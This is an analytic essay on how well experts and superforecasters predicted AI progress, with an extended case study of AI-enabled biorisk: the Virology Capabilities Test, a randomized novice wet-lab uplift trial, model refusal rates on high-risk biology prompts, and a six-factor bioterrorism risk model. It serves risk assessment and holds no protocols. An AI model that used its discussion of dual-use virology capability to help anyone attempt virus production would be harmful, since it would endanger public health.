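Both groups put artificial general intelligence (AGI) much further off. The survey defined it as a commercial AI system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These forecasts assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance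 of arriving moves to around 2057, if we interpolate linearly between the panel's published figures.

Small differences in wording can change what a forecast means. In its first LEAP results, the institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030, which isn't a probability. The institute corrected its text.

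AI researchers are no more consistent when they answer surveys of their own profession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates were earlier than in a survey one year before, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Changes of wording within a single definition can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Individual specialists change their minds too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks the forecasts of researchers behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

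Sarma and colleagues conclude that there are still too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration on AGI.

### Optimists in an optimistic period

People who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it, which makes their recent success at forecasting hard to interpret. If progress happens to be fast, optimists will look like good forecasters whether or not they have any special knowledge.

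Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through a newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for test scores at the end of 2025 were good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 88% on a software test where the best model reached 81%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test where it reached 82%.

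They did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. OpenAI decides its own ratings, so predicting the change required knowledge of the company as well as of the danger. They also expected the public to become more worried about technology than it did, so their errors were not all underestimates.

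Within this group, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so optimism alone doesn't explain the good test forecasts either.

Company leaders are the most optimistic forecasters, and how accurate they were depends on how much delay one allows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding favours his earlier view, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too low.

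*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades predictions by their deadlines and reaches a less flattering result. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would win an olympiad gold medal came true on time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, although it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Five well-known predictions are not a representative sample, but Geoffrey Hinton's miss is a useful warning. Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. That forecast depended on how radiologists work and what hospitals need from them, as well as on how well AI can read a scan.

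Staff at AI companies expect more of AI than outsiders do. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) found that 91% of the employees who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Employees may know about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial and reputational stake in the answer. The survey can't separate these explanations.

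LEAP found no such divide between people in industry and other experts, but only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies. Just 57 of the 1,640 people on Murphy and colleagues' industry list completed a survey. Adjusting for observable differences between participants and the people on the original lists left the main results unchanged. But such an adjustment can't show whether the people building the most advanced systems are both too busy for a monthly survey and more likely to expect faster progress.

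### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The 2022 tournament gives little support for choosing judges of AI harm by how well they forecast AI progress. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats to humanity, especially from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did almost nothing to bring the two sides together. Short-run accuracy gave no reason to favour either side, since its correlations with estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

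An assessor who kept only the most accurate forecasters would therefore still have faced much the same disagreement. Forecasters who are more accurate about AI in particular may still judge AI risk better, but four correlated questions aren't enough to tell, and the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were. One explanation is that people forecast more carefully when they expect to find out soon whether they were right, and otherwise look for confirmation of what they already believe. If so, a good record of forecasting next year's test scores is little evidence that the same person has thought carefully about the number of deaths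 in 2070.

More questions from the tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

Views on harm from AI have meanwhile moved closer together, at least on the LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The survey also asked for the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under two descriptions of AI in 2030. The median expert said 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical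 tasks. Specifying the capability lets people estimate the harm without also having to predict how fast AI will improve.

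## A survey that separated AI virology skill from epidemic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this approach on a much narrower harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biologists and superforecasters when large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would reach certain skills in biology, and how likely a large epidemic would be if they did. Models reached one of these skills within months, roughly five years earlier than most respondents had forecast. Because the survey had asked for the two judgments separately, anyone could correct the skill forecast without asking about epidemic risk again.

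### Who answered, and what they forecast

Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its 46 experts from the faculty of top molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, past attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory work only. Nearly four in five had a doctorate. The other 22 participants were superforecasters.

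None of these recruitment routes targeted people who build or test AI systems, although some workshop attendees probably knew a good deal about these systems. So domain practitioners and generalists judged AI capability, and few capability specialists took part.

Participants forecast the epidemic risk without assuming anything about AI. They also forecast it for 13 scenarios, each of which supposed that AI had reached a particular result on a test in the first quarter of 2026. A forecast that assumes something else has happened is a *conditional forecast*. Participants then said separately when they expected AI to reach those results.

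The timing question requires a capability judgment, and the change in risk between scenarios requires a linking judgment. The survey required very little judgment of harm, because it set a minimum death toll in advance and counted an epidemic that kills 100,001 people the same as one that kills ten million.

The median expert forecast a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At the minimum death toll, that is an increase from 300 expected deaths a year to 1,500. Several other AI skills raised the forecast by a similar amount. Superforecasters gave similar answers, so it made little difference which group judged how AI skill would affect epidemic risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a comparable increase, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year,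 using a step-by-step model of lone attackers. Righetti also worked on the survey, so the two results aren't fully independent.

The two medians could agree even if individuals disagreed widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower one. Their question also included epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage and counted laboratory accidents as human-caused.

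If the 0.3% includes accidents, the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises by a larger factor than the total risk. Suppose a third of the 0.3% is accidents and AI doesn't affect those. The risk of a deliberate epidemic then rises sevenfold, from 0.2% to 1.4%, while the total rises fivefold.

### A test that virologists wrote

The troubleshooting test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. Researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search can't answer.

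The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a strict format in which each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If errors were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time. With 89% accuracy per statement, they would get it right about 44% of the time.

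These figures are close to the real results. Human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in April 2025. The experts therefore know far more virology than a reader would infer from a 22% score, and o3's lead may come from a modest advantage on each statement. The lead was still consistent, as the Center for AI Safety reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions matched to each one's specialism.

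To meet the survey's condition, an AI had to do more than beat virologists working alone, because colleagues can catch one another's mistakes. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how well a group of experts does on the test. The institute and SecureBio compared o3 with the best of five teams and found that o3 had already matched that team.

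Measuring the capability required virologists to write the questions, check the answers and supply a human score to compare with the model's. A capability specialist could have run the test on a new model, but could not have judged whether the questions were good.

Models have kept improving since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship, released in June 2026. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, are at a similar level. On the 107 text-only questions of a revised version of the test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a score of 56.4% for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, compared with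 21.1% for experts. According to the same report, the test doesn't measure how much a model improves anyone's work in a laboratory.

### A forecast that was out of date within months

Most participants had expected AI to reach the team-level result after 2030. For most of the 13 capabilities, the experts forecast dates between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

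The mistake is partly excusable because the trend that would have made a date after 2030 hard to defend was not published until May 2025, after the survey. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that the top score on the text-only part of the virology test had risen more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, doubling at least every 15 months or so.

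Superforecasters made the same mistake as the biologists. Capability specialists might have done better. They did in the 2022 tournament, although they too underestimated AI.

### How a capability error moves the risk

The two forecasts of epidemic risk are connected by a standard rule of probability. Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches the team-level result by the first quarter of 2026, and let *r* be the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if it doesn't. The overall risk is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

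0.3% = 1.5% × p + r × (1 − p)

Since *r* can't be negative, 1.5% × *p* can't be more than 0.3%, so *p* can't be more than 20%. Someone who gave both medians and put the chance of the capability above 20% would be contradicting themselves. This limit fits the timing forecasts, because a person who expects the result after 2030 will usually give it a low chance of arriving by early 2026.

If *p* is 10%, the cases in which the capability arrives contribute 0.15 percentage points of the overall 0.3% risk. The other 0.15 points come from the remaining 90% of cases, which makes *r* about 0.17%. On these numbers, the capability multiplies the risk by nine. The more familiar comparison, 1.5% against 0.3%, gives a factor of five because the 0.3% already includes some chance that the capability arrives. *r* also includes futures in which AI reaches the same result in 2027, so it isn't the risk in a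 world without AI.

Now keep the 1.5% and the 0.17% as they are and change only *p*:

| Chance that the capability arrives in time | Overall risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 0.83% |
| 100% | 1.50% |

Someone can therefore be right about what the capability would do and still give an overall estimate that is too low, only because they misjudged AI. In this survey, that error can account for at most a factor of five, the ratio of 1.5% to 0.3%. If the survey had asked only for the overall risk, it would have produced the 0.3%, and when o3's result came out, nobody could have told how much of that figure depended on a mistaken view of AI.

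The forecasts for separate capabilities can't be added together. Two skills that each raise the forecast to 1.5% don't together raise it to 3%, because anyone who imagines AI with one of them in early 2026 is probably imagining the other as well.

### Medians don't combine the way one person's forecasts do

The rule holds for each person who forecasts consistently, but it needn't hold for the medians of a group. In this invented example, all three experts are consistent:

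| | Chance of capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Ben | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Clara | 40% | 4% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% |

The median overall risk is 0.3% and the median risk with the capability is 1.5%, as in the survey, but the median chance of the capability is 40%, twice the 20% limit. This can happen because the medians in the bottom row come from different people, with the 40% from Clara and the rest from Ben. The 20% limit therefore applies to someone whose own estimates match both median risks, and we can't use it to infer what the survey's participants believed about AI.

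This also complicates building a risk estimate from separate panels. Putting the median inputs through the formula gives 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.17%, or about 0.7%, more than twice the median of the experts' own overall estimates. The two figures measure different things, and neither is wrong. An assessor gets the lower one by asking each expert for an overall estimate and taking the median, and the higher one by taking the median of each input and then combining them. With opinions spread over a factor of 200, the gap could be much wider.

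### What safeguards were expected to do

The survey also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and to forecast the risk with and without certain safeguards. In the 50% case, the median expert forecast was a 1.25% risk. The median fell to 0.4% if governments required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders, and if AI companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

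On those figures, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. That probably overstates how much of AI's added risk they remove, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. The proper comparison is with a world that has screening but not the AI capability. If screening alone would have cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, a risk of 0.4% means AI still doubles it.

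The closed-model condition no longer holds either. Open-weight models now score above 50% on the text-only virology questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* found that ten of 13 open-weight models refused 36% or fewer of 398 high-risk biology prompts. SecureBio says that the best closed models refuse over 90% of such prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also closed, refused 66%. The 0.4% is a forecast for a policy that nobody has fully adopted, so it is no reason to think the present risk is low.

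The 1.25% is also odd beside the 1.5%. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be a far larger change than a good score on written questions, yet the median expert thought it slightly less dangerous. With 46 experts, the small difference may mean nothing, but the 1.25% should have been much higher than the 1.5%. This suggests that the experts were reacting to the general idea of powerful AI in biology without adjusting much for how powerful it was. If so, the 1.5% is evidence that such an AI system would worry experts, but it is less useful as a measure of the risk this particular test result adds.

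### Whether the conditional forecast survives the mistake

Being so wrong about AI isn't enough reason to discard the respondents' 1.5% estimate. A biologist can be bad at predicting language models and still know a lot about why attempts to make a dangerous virus fail, and the conditional forecast depends only on the second kind of knowledge. The superforecasters are harder to defend this way because they had no special knowledge of either subject, but one bad miss doesn't outweigh their long record of accurate forecasts.

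A more serious worry is that the two errors may be connected. Someone who thinks AI will match a top team of virologists in the 2030s is probably picturing the AI of the 2030s, which can do many other things too. When asked to suppose that this happens in early 2026, they may assume that those other abilities arrive then as well. o3 passed the test without them, so if respondents made that assumption, the 1.5% was a forecast for a more capable system and is too high for o3. The 1.5% could also be too low, because people who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how much it would help an attacker.

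The later survey by Parry and colleagues is weak evidence that people discount the capability once it is real. Its participants answered after o3 had met the condition, but before they learned the results of a laboratory trial with novices. Anyone who accepted the earlier conditional forecast should by then have been close to 1.5%, or if anything slightly higher, because the new question covered more kinds of disaster, but the median was 0.3%. The two surveys used partly different kinds of experts and different wording, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Some participants may not have known about o3's result, and others may have decided that written tests matter less than they had seemed to.

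The 15 people who predicted the laboratory trial most accurately had given a median risk of 0.18%, so relying on them wouldn't have brought the estimate any closer to 1.5%.

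## A laboratory trial whose result three groups tried to predict

The trial those 77 people were forecasting took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, wanted to know whether AI models that beat virologists on written questions could also help beginners do laboratory work. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system, and earlier controlled studies had found little of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise in which people planned attacks with and without a language model, neither of which involved laboratory work.

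*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted low-risk laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four-fifths of them were undergraduates, and few had any laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher. They counted as successful only if they completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

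Nine people succeeded, four with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have meant about 45 successes.

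The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, which comprised three core tasks, a warm-up and an extension. The largest gap was on a core task that involves growing cells, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

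After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. So mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little but probably didn't triple the average beginner's chances of success.

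### Who came closest

Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The table gives median forecasts, the designers' planning assumptions and the result:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
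| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters were nearly right about beginners without AI but clearly overestimated beginners with it. If the true success rate had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%. The virologists' forecasts were more than four times too high for one group of beginners and almost eight times too high for the other.

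The statistical evidence for the generalists' large apparent lead is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts of both success rates with everyone else's, and the superforecasters' with all the experts'. None of the four differences was significant. The closest to significance was the difference between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate, where a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. These tests compare averages, which a few extreme forecasts can distort, so they could have missed a real difference between the typical members of each group.

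The Forecasting Research Institute also used a bootstrap, redrawing the sample at random many times so that some respondents counted more than once and others were left out. In more than 75% of the redrawn samples, superforecasters had the lowest median, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest. This is decent evidence for that order, but a different order is still possible.

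A wider set of 12 questions about the trial provides better evidence against the virologists. The 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding no virologist among them would be about 1.5%. However, the scoring rewarded good ranges as well as good central guesses, and superforecasters get a lot of practice at giving ranges. The cut-off at 15 was also arbitrary, as the institute acknowledges.

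The last column of the table shows how much AI changes a beginner's chances, which a linking judgment depends on. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' combined model gives for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. Dividing one group median by another gives only a rough estimate of what the group's members thought. In percentage points, though, the superforecasters expected slightly less uplift than the virologists, eight points against ten. The superforecasters were clearly better at judging how good beginners are, although one might have expected virologists to do better on a question about people and laboratories.

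Every group guessed too high, so the superforecasters, who guessed lowest, came closest. In the 2022 tournament they also gave lower numbers than the experts did for AI progress, and there the lower numbers made them less accurate. A habit of expecting little to happen would explain both results, and one trial can't show whether the superforecasters were relying on that habit or had some insight into how beginners would perform.

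### Why practitioners might overrate beginners

Nobody has tested why the virologists were so far off, and 17 people is a small group to explain. Several guesses seem reasonable.

A virologist imagining a beginner may think of a new student in her own laboratory, who has a supervisor, colleagues to ask and a procedure that already works. The trial's participants had none of these. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend.

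Skills also feel easier once a person has them. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest routes need only foundational skills. They may be right about someone with more time and determination than a paid volunteer. But 144 of 153 beginners failed to complete three fairly basic tasks in eight weeks, so skills that a professional calls foundational can still be too hard for most people.

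The need to complete all three tasks may have misled people too. Someone who gives beginners a two-in-three chance at each task, and treats the tasks as independent, gets 30% for all three, which was the virologists' median. A two-in-three chance could seem plausible to someone who does this work every week.

Multiplying the success rates for individual tasks can also give far too low an estimate of overall success. In the internet-only group, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants completed the three core tasks. The product of these rates is 1.2%, but 6.6% of participants completed all three. Participants had to pass one of the tasks before they could attempt another, and the same capable people presumably did well at several. A risk model that multiplied the three rates would have underestimated these beginners' success rate by a factor of more than five, even though each rate was correct.

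Although the designers had consulted experts and run pilots, they expected far too many people to finish. But beginners did much better than the designers expected at growing cells, which biologists usually learn from a mentor. This counts against any simple theory that experts overrate beginners. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so part of the error about AI may have little to do with biology.

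### What the result did to forecasts of an epidemic

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

The forecasts also moved much closer together, which had not happened in the 2022 tournament despite four months of argument. This may be because a measured result persuades people better than an argument does. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and people tend to move towards the group's view whether or not it is right.

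Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a larger effect. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. These figures lie close to a straight line, which would reach about 0.2% if no beginners succeeded. Taken at face value, this pattern implies that respondents think most of today's risk does not come from beginners. That makes sense, since the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. It would also explain why a fivefold uplift only about doubled the forecast risk, and why so many people did not change their forecasts after the trial.

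The 0.7% is harder to reconcile with the forecasts made before the trial. The median forecaster then expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When forecasters were asked to assume a slightly lower success rate of 25%, their median estimate of the risk more than doubled. The medians may come from different people, so individual forecasters were not necessarily inconsistent. But people may well react more strongly to an explicit assumption than to the same belief when nobody draws their attention to it. If so, the 1.5% from the institute's 2025 survey, which also asked people to assume an AI result, could be too high.

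### The same beginners' problem on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), published in the same month as Active Site's study, found a much larger effect. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, gave 57 people with little or no background in biology eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone.

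The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the change in accuracy. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times the rate without AI, and the study's confidence interval converts to a range of 2.4 to 5.3 times. The interval for a typical laboratory task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the results.

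On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. But on most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, it scored 49%, against 25% for novices with AI. So a novice could do well on these problems by copying the model's answer, and would often have done better by relying on it more. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the model's advice by hand, several times, without spoiling anything.

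The participants differed as well. Ten people answered all the written questions, using AI for some tasks and not others, and some participants had experience in testing language models. Active Site's participants had a four-hour introduction to using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. They haven't tested this, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

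The computer study provides some support for this. When novices with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake can waste days of laboratory work, whereas a test-taker who makes one loses only a single question.

AI also helps beginners less when they already have a good source. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from AI on one long virology problem, where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less reliable. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

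### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that a lack of hands-on skill was only part of what stopped beginners, though many people read the laboratory result as proof that it was the main obstacle. The three researchers looked at how participants chose materials for one of the core tasks, a planning step done entirely at a computer.

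The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as getting this step right because their orders included the correct materials. Many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, and the models' advice had often been wrong. By the new count, only 29 used the right materials correctly, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original count of 56.

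If all 60 had received good advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed that task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, both a capability specialist and a virologist could have missed the problem. The specialist would have expected good advice based on the virology scores, and the virologist might have expected good advice to be useless to people without hands-on laboratory skill.

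### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Some of this work took place at SecureBio, which has taken a side in the debate by arguing publicly that inexperience offers little protection. But it is fairly easy to check whether the models' advice is correct. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as something for the future.

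The other evidence on people using AI is harder to compare. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. The institute also found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". A few of Active Site's beginners also succeeded, with and without AI, so the institute's finding means little without the success rate of novices who had no model. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on a virology protocol and the other on a catastrophe scenario.

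Tests of AI working alone suggest that newer models still have trouble with laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. However, choosing the next step in drug research is harder than following an established procedure, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's isn't always wrong.

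Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that researchers should run such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. Righetti also warns that a trial may understate what AI can do outside the trial, because people get better at using the models and others build tools on top of them. The trial did at least settle how well beginners do without AI. Experts had disagreed about this, and any later trial needs it as a comparison.

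After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted the success rate for people with AI if the trial were repeated. Their median forecast was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030, and half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. Before the trial they had expected 27% with weaker models, so they may have gone from overestimating AI to underestimating it.

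## From a test result to expected deaths in a bioterrorism model

If a future trial did find that AI helps beginners make viruses, someone would still have to work out how much more likely an epidemic had become. Righetti tried to do this in his 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. He imagined a clear trial result and estimated how it would change the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. He defines a "lone attacker" as up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, and an "epidemic" as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

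In the imagined result, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make an influenza virus within three months. With AI, they also write attack plans that national security judges rate as "satisfactory". No trial has found anything like this. Hong and colleagues reported a confidence interval that extends to a gain of about 11 points, but on safer stand-in tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect, but it can't be used here because the model requires a success rate in a laboratory.

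### Six numbers

Righetti multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the education and money to try
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share of those would get past the police and other practical obstacles
- how many would want to
- how often an attack becomes an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic kills

He estimates the first four separately for three groups. The arrows show where he changes a number once AI has reached the imagined result.

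| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, he gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which then kills 2.5 million people on average. (His summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but his detailed tables show that it is the share who succeed. The 26% is also 33% in one place and 50% in another.)

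For the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attacks per million such people per year, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.6%. The other two groups raise it to about 0.8%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. The same calculation with AI gives 1.1%.

Righetti then ran the model 100,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) also gave estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The baseline is the risk before AI reaches the imagined result.

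| | Epidemic risk per year, baseline | Epidemic risk per year, with AI | Deaths per year, baseline | Deaths per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
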